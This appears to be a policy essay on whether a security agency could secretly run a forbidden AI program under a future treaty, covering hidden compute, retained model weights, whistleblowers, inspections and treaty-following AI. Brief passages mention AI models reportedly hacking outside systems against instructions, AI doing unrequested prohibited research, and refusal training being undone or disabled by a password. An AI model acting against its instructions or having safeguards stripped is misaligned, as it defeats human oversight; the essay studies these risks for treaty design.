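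The programs that Brazil, South Africa and Taiwan closed were all nuclear, which supports Koblentz's view that biological programs are harder to control. Uranium and reactors take years to replace once a leader removes them, but a biologist can keep the important part of a program in a freezer. However, all three countries were also moving toward democracy, and Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence. There are too few cases to separate these explanations.

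It may also have helped de Klerk and Collor that they had no treaty violation to confess. De Klerk could dismantle the bombs, then join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and admit to the program later. Gorbachev did not have that option with the biological program. A government that wants an agency to give up banned work might have more success if there were an amnesty period for declaring old violations, although that would also reward agencies that had cheated.

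Size also seems to matter, since in none of these cases did an agency completely hide a large domestic program from its leader for years. The Soviet generals came closest, but they seem to have hidden the program's details more than its existence.

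## Could a security agency run a covert AI program without its leaders' approval?

As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits how capable an AI system may be, so no agency can yet break one. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires its parties to protect human rights and democracy when they use AI. But it does not limit what they build, and they need not apply it to national security. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A security agency could therefore do a great deal of AI work in secret without violating either.

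American commitments on AI are mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" and leaves the companies to police themselves. President Trump called it "morally binding". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies did not sign it.

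The United States and China have made only general statements. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement appears in no joint text, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Because it concerns how militaries use AI, an agency could secretly train a very powerful model without violating it, as long as a person approved each attack.

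The question therefore concerns a future agreement, and several groups have sketched one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Governments would monitor large groups of AI chips and prohibit some research. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. People who want such agreements produced most of the estimates of how easily somebody could cheat. They generally imagine a whole state cheating, whereas an agency acting alone would also have to deceive its own leader.

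### Chips and electricity

An AI program's most visible need is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Specialists often measure it in equivalents of the H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022.

Some AI research needs very little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports a study by Barnett of the technical innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight H100s fit in a single server, cost roughly $250,000 and draw about 11 kilowatts with cooling, as much as a few electric ovens. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. A head of government would have little chance of finding one in their own defence ministry, which probably owns thousands of servers.

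But Barnett's study covers ideas that ended up in successful models. A laboratory also has to try many ideas that fail, and it cannot always identify them from small tests. Scher cites industry researchers who say that many ideas work in small experiments and then disappoint in larger ones. Scher also cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that several of the most important innovations help by different amounts at different scales. An agency with one server could therefore collect promising ideas for years without learning which ones mattered.

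The agency would also have to train a model. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) assumes that a cheater could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations with the equivalent of about 200 H100 chips, spread over 13 small sites. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more computation than that poses systemic risks. A run ten times as large would take about 2,000 chips. Leading companies had passed runs of that larger size by 2025, so an agency that managed one would produce a model well behind today's best, unless it had also found better methods.

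According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), outsiders could not completely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100 equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. Of the 20.2 million chips the paper counts as produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Many of the others are probably traceable too, which would leave roughly a million. That figure is a generous upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, since the untraced chips presumably belong to many different owners.

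A site with 100,000 H100 chips would use about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Someone would have to build the power lines and pay for the electricity, so an agency could not easily hide the site from a leader who had ordered his own officials to look for it. The agency might still persuade him that the computers were being used for something else.

### What a determined state could hide

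The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed public estimate of how much AI compute China could obtain covertly. It assumes that China starts diverting chips competently a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out its side well. China could then obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence of cheating, a range the project gives an 80 percent chance of containing the true figure. The scenario has about 200 million H100 equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so China's share would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100 equivalents.

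| H100 equivalents | What they would allow | Power if all were H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About half of the innovations Barnett studied | 11 kilowatts |
| About 200 | A training run of 10²⁵ operations | 0.3 megawatts |
| About 2,000 | A training run of 10²⁶ operations | 3 megawatts |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | A hidden site that outsiders could not fully rule out | 14 to 140 megawatts |
| 200,000 to 2.8 million | China's secret effort in *AI 2040* | 280 to 3,900 megawatts |

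(Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, so the power figures are too high for a program that could get them.)

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, estimates that China could hide at most about 1.5 percent of the compute. The project calculates that a secret program with that much compute would need more than a decade to reach a decisive military advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts about 99 percent of AI compute in large data centres that governments could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently by a member of the team, says a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. It gives such a project about a 10 percent chance of building AI as good as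 top human experts undetected by 2040, and the deal about a 50 percent chance of dissolving or badly weakening by then.

These figures come from a model that relies on many judgements, and the authors say they disagreed with one another about this part. There is firmer evidence about smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found multimillion-dollar contracts that included restricted chips and went through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

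Smugglers have thus moved chips on a very large scale against the wishes of the US government, whose rules they broke. Beijing had no obvious reason to stop them, and nothing in either study suggests that the buyers were hiding their purchases from Xi. The trade does, however, give an agency a source of chips that its own government may never have listed. If Xi later signed an agreement and declared China's chips, an agency could leave some off the inventory, and he would be in much the same position as South Korea's ministers with the laser experiments.

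An agency acting alone would probably obtain far less computing power than the state effort in *AI 2040*. A state can get help from its customs service, chip makers and electricity companies, but an agency would have to avoid them, and after an agreement some of them would be looking for hidden chips on the leader's orders. If the agency obtained a hundredth of what the state did, it would have between 2,000 and 28,000 H100 equivalents. That fraction is invented, but the estimate suggests that an agency could plausibly do serious research in secret, though it would struggle to keep up with the companies that built the most capable systems before the agreement.

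### Replacing people with AI

The historical programs needed a lot of people. Vector alone employed thousands, and many without clearance must have guessed what the work was for. Scher thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide are able to advance the most capable AI. Most of them work for a few companies, and they publish, change jobs and gossip. If a hundred of them went to work for a defence ministry, their former colleagues would notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

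AI could remove much of this difficulty by doing the research itself, so that a secret program would no longer need experts, only compute. Companies are already trying to automate their own engineers and researchers, and Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of the work, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement enters into force.

Suppose each person who knows about a program has a 1 percent chance each year of telling somebody who can stop it, and that they decide independently. Over five years, a program with 100 people would have a 99 percent chance of exposure, while one with 10 people would have a 39 percent chance. These numbers are only illustrative, and real people influence one another, but the number of people who know has a large effect. Insiders contributed to nearly all the discoveries in elected governments, and Pasechnik's defection exposed the Soviet biological program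 to the West. A program run by ten officials and a large number of AI workers would have very few people who could expose it.

A covert AI program would also have fewer people who could warn the leader. Gordon's shellfish toxin stayed in a freezer for five years partly because only he and his two colleagues in the branch had decided to keep it.

However, the AI workers need chips to run on. An agency that replaces a hundred scientists with AI has fewer people who might reveal the program, but its electricity use and purchase records might expose it. Scher notes that running a model takes relatively few chips compared with training one, so replacing the scientists probably still makes the program easier to hide.

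The agency would also need a model capable of doing research. It could steal one. Scher doubts that companies' security would withstand a well-resourced state, and intelligence agencies routinely break into foreign computers. It could also use freely available models, which lag behind the best by several months. Whether the agency could evade an agreement would depend heavily on timing. If the agreement froze progress before AI could do research by itself, neither source would provide a suitable model, and the agency would have to hire people instead.

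No secret program is known to have replaced its scientists with AI, so all this is conjecture. AI workers might also be less discreet than human ones, since they may leave detailed records of what they did. Companies train their models to refuse some requests, but an agency with its own copy of a model could probably overcome the refusals. The agency would have more trouble being sure what the system was doing. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's models had begun hacking outside systems months after executives dismissed internal warnings. If AI systems at a company can act against their instructions, systems in a military laboratory might do prohibited research that neither the leader nor the agency's director had asked for. None of the categories used for Gorbachev's generals quite fits that case, although the state would still be responsible.

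### Money and cover

A state could easily afford an AI program that would be expensive for a laboratory. At about $30,000 a chip, 2,000 H100s would cost $60 million and 28,000 would cost $840 million, excluding buildings and power. The smaller set would cost more than the simple germ plant in Koblentz's figures, and the larger about as much as a plant for nuclear material. The United States spent just over $100 billion on intelligence in 2024. The larger set would have taken less than 1 percent of that budget, whose details are secret from most of the government.

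Security agencies already have lawful reasons to own large computers, such as breaking codes, analysing satellite images and defending networks. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates American nuclear weapons on more than 40,000 processors of a kind that can also train AI. Its existence is public and its purpose is legitimate, but a president visiting the building would see the same machines whatever they were calculating, much as a visitor to a Soviet vaccine institute saw ordinary fermenters.

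AI is a little more like biology than uranium enrichment because a computer can switch from permitted to forbidden work in minutes and switch back before an inspection. Anyone disguising an enrichment plant as something else has to explain its centrifuges. But biological agents can leave traces on equipment, whereas a computer has records of past work only if somebody has arranged to keep them and its operators have not erased them.

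### Dependence on private companies

Unlike the Soviet biologists and Khan, most of the people who build the most capable AI do not work for the state. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that most advanced AI development takes place in companies, and analyses what would happen if the American government took direct control of it. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examine how China's armed forces draw on civilian AI.

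A security agency that wants a powerful model usually has to ask its developer for it. According to EY, a consultancy, the Commerce Department's testing centre sees some American models before release because it signed voluntary agreements with their developers in May 2026. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the dispute became public within weeks. Trump settled it himself by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

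That dispute is decent evidence that an agency can't easily use a private company for something the company objects to without the president hearing about it. It is weaker evidence about a company that has no objection. Lohmann's shipyards built submarines for the German navy without involving the Reichstag, and Khan's suppliers mostly sold him what he asked for. A computer maker would sell a defence ministry 2,000 chips without asking why it wanted them.

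An agreement could also weaken this protection. Scher guesses that a ban might cut effort on restricted research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, mostly because people would fear prison and investors would leave. Many highly paid researchers would then be looking for other work. Some would accept an offer from a security service that told them the work was legal, secret and vital to the country. The KGB told Soviet biologists the same thing, and said that the Americans were doing such work too. South Africa's former bomb contractors later worked for Khan.

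### China's satellite, fighter and balloon

On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile, scattering thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. No treaty banned such tests. The Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm the test until 12 days later. Stephen Hadley, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, wondered publicly how high up in the Chinese government people had known about the test and approved it.

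Bates Gill and Martin Kleiber, two American analysts, argued that year that the army had probably gone ahead without consulting the rest of the foreign policy bureaucracy. The ministry's long silence supports their view. But President Hu Jintao also chaired the commission that commands the armed forces, and China had launched the same type of missile at least twice before without hitting a satellite. It is hard to believe Hu did not know about a program with several test flights, though he may not have known the date or understood how much debris the test would create.

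In a similar case exactly four years later, the air force first flew its new J-20 stealth fighter in public while the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, was in Beijing to improve relations. When Gates asked about the flight, Hu told him it had nothing to do with the visit. Gates said afterwards that the civilian leaders had seemed surprised. If Hu was surprised, it can only have been by the timing, because photographs of the aircraft were already on the internet.

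The third case is the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. China said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. In June, the day after his secretary of state left Beijing, President Joe Biden told donors that Xi had been embarrassed because he had not known where the balloon was. Biden was trying to repair relations, so he had a reason to blame Xi's subordinates. American officials had said that the balloon belonged to a fleet that had flown over more than 40 countries. Xi may well have known about the fleet without knowing where this balloon was.

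In all three cases, the evidence supports at most that a leader did not know about a particular event in a program he had approved or could easily have learned about. It does not show that an agency secretly ran a program its leader had forbidden. A leader's ignorance of a single event would still matter under an AI agreement, because one large training run could be a violation, and a general might regard it as a detail of a program the leader had already approved.

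Xi has since shown that he is willing to punish senior officers. In 2023 he replaced the commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's nuclear missiles, and the next year the Communist Party expelled two former defence ministers for corruption. Under Feaver's theory, a Chinese general who hid an AI program should think it very likely that he would be punished if Xi found out. But the purges are also evidence that senior officers had hidden bribes from Xi, or thought they could, even in the Rocket Force, where he had most reason to want honest reports.

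### American agencies and what presidents know

Evidence from the United States is better because courts and journalists have exposed more of it. Starting in 2006, a secret court let the National Security Agency collect Americans' telephone records on the condition that it search them only for numbers it reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. In January 2009 the government told the court that the agency had been breaking this condition all along. Every day the agency had compared new records with a list of about 17,800 numbers, but fewer than 2,000 of them met the court's standard.

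The agency said that nobody there had a complete technical understanding of the system, which may have been a convenient explanation. The court ordered the government to explain and relied on the agency's own review rather than investigating for itself. Judge Reggie Walton's order of March 2009 was scathing. The problem had come to light only because Justice Department lawyers questioned the practice after a briefing at the agency. The episode is probably the closest historical parallel to what could happen with AI. Engineers built a complicated system, lawyers described it to a judge in terms the engineers understood differently, and the description was wrong for more than two years. A leader who forbade certain AI research would depend on a similar chain of people to tell him what his agencies' computers were doing.

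In October 2013, after reports that the National Security Agency had monitored German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, American officials told the Wall Street Journal that President Barack Obama had learned only that summer that the agency was monitoring some 35 foreign leaders. They said that he set intelligence priorities but did not approve individual targets. A German newspaper reported that the agency's director had told him about Merkel in 2010, which the agency denied. The officials' account would protect Obama, so it deserves some suspicion, but their description of how the work was divided is believable because presidents approve the purpose of surveillance and rarely see the list of targets.

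Much less is public about classified AI. In October 2024, Biden signed a memorandum directing the security agencies to adopt the most capable AI and forbidding some uses of it. An annex to the memorandum remains secret. Contracts with AI companies followed. There is no public evidence that any American agency is training powerful models against the president's wishes. This is weak reassurance, because the public would not expect to see such evidence even if this were happening, and no president has yet forbidden agencies to train such models.

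### Attention from the top

Trump and Xi now deal with AI personally. They have discussed it at two summits in three months, and Trump met with the heads of the companies to sign the accord. No Soviet leader seems to have given biological weapons comparable attention. It is harder to deceive a leader who asks about a subject every week, and officials have more to fear if he discovers the deception.

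A leader who follows AI closely must still ask the right questions to discover a covert program. Most political attention to AI goes to companies, chips and competition with the rival country. Gorbachev paid close attention to arms control, and officials still misled him about biological weapons. A leader's interest in AI also makes a secret program more attractive to his agencies, because they see that AI is important, and makes him more likely to want one himself.

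The worked example with time horizons supports the same conclusion, because the leader and the agency disagreed only over programs that took 5 to 16 years to pay off. If a forbidden AI program with the same cost and payoff took two years, the payoff would be worth about 58 to the leader today, well above the cost of 30. He would want the program too, so the agency would have no need to hide it from him. The most likely violation of an agreement while AI is advancing quickly is therefore one that the leader orders.

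A successful agreement might change that. If monitoring slowed a secret program to the point that it took ten years, the payoff would be worth about 6 to the leader and 49 to the agency, so the leader would want to stop and the agency would want to continue. These numbers are invented, and a leader who cared about his country's long-term position would reason differently. But the example suggests that disobedience by agencies could become a worse problem after the first few years of an agreement, when the leaders who signed it have left office and their successors have stopped asking about compliance.

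Even then, an agency would find it easier to keep a model than to build one. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which fit on a few hard drives. An agency that had used a powerful model lawfully before a ban could copy the weights and report that it had deleted them. It would need no new scientists or buildings, and running the model occasionally would take far fewer chips than training it had. This also has the clearest precedent of all the ways an agency might violate an AI agreement without its leader's knowledge. Gordon's branch kept the shellfish toxin because it had taken years to make and might be useful one day, and officials could say the same about a model that had cost billions of dollars.

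## How could an AI agreement deter or detect a violation by an agency?

If an agency secretly kept a copy of a banned AI model and another country found out, sanctions would hurt the agency's whole country, and the agency itself would suffer very little of the harm. Anyone designing an AI agreement therefore has to consider who would be hurt by the penalties and whether those people could have stopped the violation.

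### Who pays for a violation

Suppose that other countries have an even chance of detecting a secret program, and that sanctions would then cost the state 100. The leader answers for the whole country, so he expects to lose 0.5 × 100 = 50. The agency bears only 5 percent of the damage, perhaps through a smaller budget, so it expects to lose 2.5. If the program is worth 20 to the agency, it continues. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

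Doubling the sanctions raises the agency's expected loss to only 5. They would have to exceed 800 to deter the agency directly.

Larger sanctions can still work by giving the leader a reason to search the agency. Suppose he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it has a secret program, and that he would lose 30 from a thorough search, mostly through quarrels with his generals. If he would lose 50 from sanctions, his expected loss from doing nothing is 0.4 × 50 = 20, so he doesn't search. Doubling the sanctions raises this to 40, which makes the search worthwhile if it is certain to find the program. But if the agency controls what his inspectors see, and they would find the program only half the time, the search saves him 20 and isn't worth the loss of 30. Sanctions on Russia in 1992 would have faced this problem, because Yeltsin relied on weapons officials to enforce his ban.

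Punishing individuals can deter a violation if punishment is likely enough. Suppose the program is worth 20 to the agency's director, and a prison sentence would be a loss of 100 to him. If he has an even chance of discovery, and discovery leads to prison four times out of five, he expects to lose 40 and stops. If discovery leads to prison only one time in ten, he expects to lose 5 and continues. The historical cases look more like the second calculation, since Pakistan pardoned Khan and Germany gave Lohmann a pension.

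*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require each country to penalise people and organisations that do forbidden AI research, severely enough to deter them. It suggests in a footnote that governments might extend crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a superior's order is no defence to crimes against humanity. Military commanders can also be liable for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to prevent, so a general would have a reason to check whether their forces were doing forbidden research. But neither the United States nor China has joined the court.

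The Chemical Weapons Convention already has a more modest version of personal liability, since it requires each party to make the banned activities a crime. But the state has to prosecute its own officials, and it may fear what a trial would expose, as in Lohmann's case. A leader who privately approved of the work can issue a pardon. Harsh penalties may also keep people quiet, because a technician who has worked on a secret program for a year would have to confess to a crime to report it, unless the law protects those who come forward.

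### The case for blaming the state anyway

Under the existing rule, a state is responsible for what its agencies do, even when they disobey orders. Punishing a country whose leader was deceived may seem unfair, but the rule gives leaders a reason to look harder for violations, and other governments don't have to prove what a leader knew. If an agreement excused such countries, a leader who could plausibly claim ignorance would have little to lose from a violation and little reason to look for one. His officials would learn to leave awkward facts out of their reports.

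This strict liability can discourage a leader who finds a violation from reporting it. If he reports the program and the state receives the full penalty, he loses 100. If he closes it quietly and there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone finds out, he expects to lose 10. He will therefore report it only if the penalty for a violation he discloses himself is less than 10.

In 2004, South Korea disclosed its laser experiments and received no penalty, an encouraging example of leniency for self-reporting. The draft agreement would allow similar leniency, because its governing council could choose responses ranging from extra monitoring to sanctions. Greatly reducing the penalty for self-reported violations would keep most of the benefit of strict liability, though agencies might come to expect that leaders who caught them would also be penalized lightly. Punishing the individuals responsible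 as well would partly correct for this.

### The accuser's dilemma

A government that detects a violation abroad often has to respond before knowing whether the other country's leader ordered it. In 1990 the United States and Britain raised the Soviet biological program only in private, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev. A public accusation might have helped the officers and officials who already opposed his arms treaties. But because the complaints were private, Gorbachev could deny everything with almost no consequences.

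A quiet warning was reasonable in May 1990. If Gorbachev had been ignorant of the program, it would have given him the facts and a chance to act without humiliation. Keeping the matter quiet was much harder to defend after Shevardnadze flatly denied the program in August. By then, a leader who wanted the truth could have sent his own people into the institutes.

An accuser could privately ask a leader to act by a deadline instead of giving an explanation, for example by letting inspectors into a named building within three weeks. A deceived leader who still controlled his agencies could agree. A refusal would not show whether the leader was guilty or powerless, but the accuser would learn that private talks were unlikely to end the prohibited work.

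Under the draft agreement, a country with a concern would notify both the accused government and the agreement's governing council. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Five days is very little time for a leader to investigate his own military, so he would probably have to ask the agency under suspicion what to say. A misleading answer could reach him well before the deadline, just as Zaikov's letter reached Gorbachev only a day after the ambassadors' protest.

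Waiting is also risky with AI. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that governments get no useful warning if they detect a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied. The two years of quiet diplomacy that followed the 1990 protest would be far too long. Daley also warns that security officials can use any remaining doubt about compliance to demand stricter checks. An accusing government may therefore have to resist pressure from its own agencies, some of which would like the agreement to fail.

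### Whistleblowers

Insiders exposed many of the historical violations, but several were punished for it. Mirzayanov went to prison, and Uglev lost his job for supporting him. The draft agreement would forbid retaliation against employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report violations in good faith, or against their families. Confidentiality clauses in whistleblowers' contracts would not bind them. They could report anonymously to the agreement's technical body, and other countries would offer them asylum and safe passage. Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have no comparable means of protecting an informant from his own government.

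Governments have some experience with offering asylum. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 people a year, plus their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists and other specialists.

Scher, who also helped write the draft agreement, suggests paying informants. His model is a program at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty organisation would need another source of money, since it would not collect fines from companies. The draft's commentary also raises the objection that governments may see the payments as a bribe to betray one's country.

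Compartmentation can keep insiders from knowing that there is anything to report. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest letting employees confidentially read some of what their employer has declared to inspectors and meet the inspectors regularly in person. An engineer could then notice that the computers he maintains are missing from the declaration. This would have helped at Soviet institutes, where many staff had never seen the treaty's ban on the weapons they were making. But this approach works only if the agency admits the site exists, and it gives staff sensitive information they could leak.

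Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to use but doubt how well they would work against a small, carefully chosen and loyal group. For comparison, the papers on the large AI models GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini each list between 287 and 1,254 contributors.

Secrecy laws are probably the biggest obstacle to reporting a violation. The draft agreement cancels confidentiality contracts, but an intelligence officer who tells foreigners about a classified program usually breaks a criminal law. A country that joined would have to change its laws to let officers speak to a body where its main rival had a seat. Few legislatures would readily agree to this, and governments would worry that spies might pass on other secrets while claiming to report a violation.

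A domestic reporting channel is easier to accept and may suit this problem better, because an official who tells the president about a rogue program is not betraying anyone. But the channel must reach someone outside the agency. American law lets the defence secretary "waive" normal reporting for the most secret military programs, so that only the leaders and a few staff of certain congressional committees hear about them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) propose ending this practice for weapons developed with powerful AI. They aim to reassure rivals about American intentions, but the change would also make it harder for an agency to hide such work from Congress. They acknowledge that it might alarm rivals by suggesting that new weapons were close.

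### Interviews

Some people who would never volunteer information may reveal it when an inspector asks. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. The draft agreement would have the United States and China interview researchers who used to work on restricted subjects or now work on closely related ones. Scher proposes interviewing officials who might know of a secret program as well.

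When Berdennikov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, wanted to know whether the biological work continued, he could only ask Biopreparat as an organisation. An inspector who instead questioned twenty people separately about where they worked last March and who paid for the computers might get inconsistent answers.

Both proposals would let the researcher's own government oversee the interview, to prevent intimidation by the foreigners. But an official in the room could also intimidate the researcher. When Urban visited the St Petersburg institute, a scientist there would only whisper that the director was lying. A neutral observer might be a better safeguard, if the two governments could agree on one.

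Researchers disagree about whether to develop better lie detectors. Scher would sponsor the research and notes that even a weak signal could justify a closer look. Baker and colleagues recommend against it because governments could abuse the technology. The CIA and the National Security Agency already require polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that these screen staff reliably. Suppose that 10 people in an agency of 1,000 know about a secret program, and that a test catches 8 of them but also wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. It would flag 107 people, 99 of them innocent. The leader would have a shorter list of people to investigate, but he could not safely punish anyone based on the test alone.

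### Signed statements

After the CIA's toxin came to light, the treaty negotiator James Leonard wanted the people who handle such material to certify in writing that they complied. Scher proposes a version for AI in which at least five employees from different divisions would periodically declare that nobody in their organisation is doing or planning forbidden research. One model is American company law, which since 2002 has required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports and allows prison sentences for certifying false ones.

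Scher considers signed statements cheap but ineffective against a highly competent cheat. Many signers could honestly deny a violation because they didn't know about it. At Vector, only about 30 employees were cleared to know that the work was for weapons, so five employees picked at random would have had a 3.5 percent chance of including one of them. It would make more sense for someone outside the agency to choose signers by what their jobs require them to know, such as those who buy the chips, pay for the electricity or hold the passwords.

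Signed statements may be most useful for a model that an agency used lawfully before a ban and then had to delete. Copies on a hard drive use no electricity, so an inspector has little to detect. If everyone who had access to the model signed a statement that no copies remained, an official like Gordon could no longer say that nobody had told him to destroy it. He could still lie, but he would risk prison for something he might otherwise have justified to himself as following vague instructions.

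### Short-notice inspections of military sites

Under the draft agreement, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision by the governing council. During that time, officials from another country could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. These rules would avoid the kind of procedural arguments that kept foreigners out of Russia's military laboratories for years.

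But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and the United States and China would be its first members. Unless the final treaty excluded the accused country from the vote, either could block an inspection of its own sites. To stop an inspection, an agency would then only need to persuade its leader that the visit threatened national security. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors on the team. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger in this respect, since a country cannot refuse a challenge inspection.

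Twenty-four hours would also give a computer operator time to delete records, start a permitted task, or carry out a hard drive in his pocket. Scher suggests international search warrants that would cover files as well as buildings. Researchers usually keep notes on their experiments, so a search might find evidence even after the computers had been switched back to permitted tasks. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve these warrants.

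The draft agreement allows more automatic monitoring and less physical access for computers at sensitive military and intelligence sites, because the agencies that run them may refuse anything else. The commentary acknowledges that this could look unfair. It would also give an agency an obvious place to hide forbidden work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests keeping AI data centres off military bases so that inspectors could visit them without seeing anything else secret, and estimates that this could be done within one to two years. This would help with declared data centres, but a military that used AI every day would insist on keeping some of its chips at its own sites.

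The reluctance has a real basis. Daley explains that inspectors who check how a data centre is being used could also learn which sites do military work and how quickly a country could start a large project. When a government withholds information to protect such secrets, the other side has more doubts and asks for more access. Daley thinks inspections should reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, but is unsure whether this can work against a determined state. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to solve a similar problem in 1963. Under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They instead agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

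A leader can search his own agencies without exposing anything to foreigners. The draft agreement would have each country put a domestic agency in charge of enforcing the research ban. A new inspectorate that reported directly to the leader, with its own technical staff and the right to enter any building, could avoid some of Yeltsin's mistakes. If the defence ministry got the job instead, the people most likely to break the rules would decide who could enter its buildings.

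### Orders from the leader

Scher also proposes that leaders publicly declare it a serious offence to take part in forbidden AI research, even under orders, and encourage staff to report such research. Soldiers and intelligence officers normally assume that orders from above are lawful. Soviet biologists had no such declaration from Gorbachev to weigh against the KGB's assurances about their work.

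Scher's precedent is an order James Schlesinger gave as CIA director on 9 May 1973. The Watergate investigations had just revealed that the agency had helped a former officer who burgled the office of a psychiatrist treating Daniel Ellsberg, the man who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Schlesinger's *Memorandum for All CIA Employees from the Director* instructed all employees to tell him about any activity, past or present, that might fall outside the agency's legal charter, and invited former employees to do the same. They only had to telephone his secretary and say they wanted to talk about "activities outside CIA's charter". He also made it a standing rule that anyone given an instruction that seemed to conflict with the charter must inform the director immediately. Another copy of the memorandum, released by the CIA, includes his explanation that he was "determined that the law shall be respected".

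The replies filled 693 pages, which became known as the "Family Jewels". This is good evidence that staff will report a great deal when the person at the top asks plainly and tells them whom to call. But the shellfish toxin was in a CIA storeroom at the time, and the agency found it only two years later, after another director had asked repeatedly. Schlesinger had asked about the agency's charter, and someone who knew about the toxin might not have thought the question covered it. An order about AI would need to name the forbidden work, and the leader would need to repeat it.

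Schlesinger's order and his staff cuts also made him unpopular. When the press learned of the report's contents in late 1974, the CIA faced a year of investigations by Congress. A leader who remembers this may prefer not to ask employees to report violations in writing.

Other governments would see the order, but a guilty leader would risk little by issuing one if all the reports came back to his own office. The order would be more convincing if staff could also report to a court, the legislature or the agreement's technical body. A leader who had approved a secret program would be taking a serious risk by inviting those reports.

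### AI that refuses to break a treaty

An agency that replaced its scientists with AI would have few employees to interview or protect. Several researchers have therefore proposed giving AI systems some of the whistleblower's role. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) describes AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, which would obey their users except where an instruction would break a chosen treaty. Before acting, an agent would assess whether its goal or planned action was lawful under the treaty, and refuse if it was not. The proposal extends law-following AI, an idea that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues introduced, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* (2026). Baker and colleagues go further, suggesting that AI engineers could also try to report violations.

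Companies already train models to follow written rules, which is a starting point for building models that follow a treaty. But Patell and Guest note that anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A developer could also build in a password that switches the rules off. Scher and Thiergart write that most research on preventing such tampering assumes an attacker who spends less than 1 percent of what the model cost to train, whereas a state might spend more than the full training cost. They estimate that developing reliable treaty-following models would take "1-100? years".

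They were thinking of a state that builds its own models, but the idea may work better against a single agency. If a company ran the model on its own computers and the agency could only send it requests, the agency could not retrain the model without the company's help. An agency with its own copy would still need someone to remove the safeguard, and Baker and colleagues point out that this person could become a whistleblower. An agency determined to cheat would presumably look for a model that had never had the safeguard.

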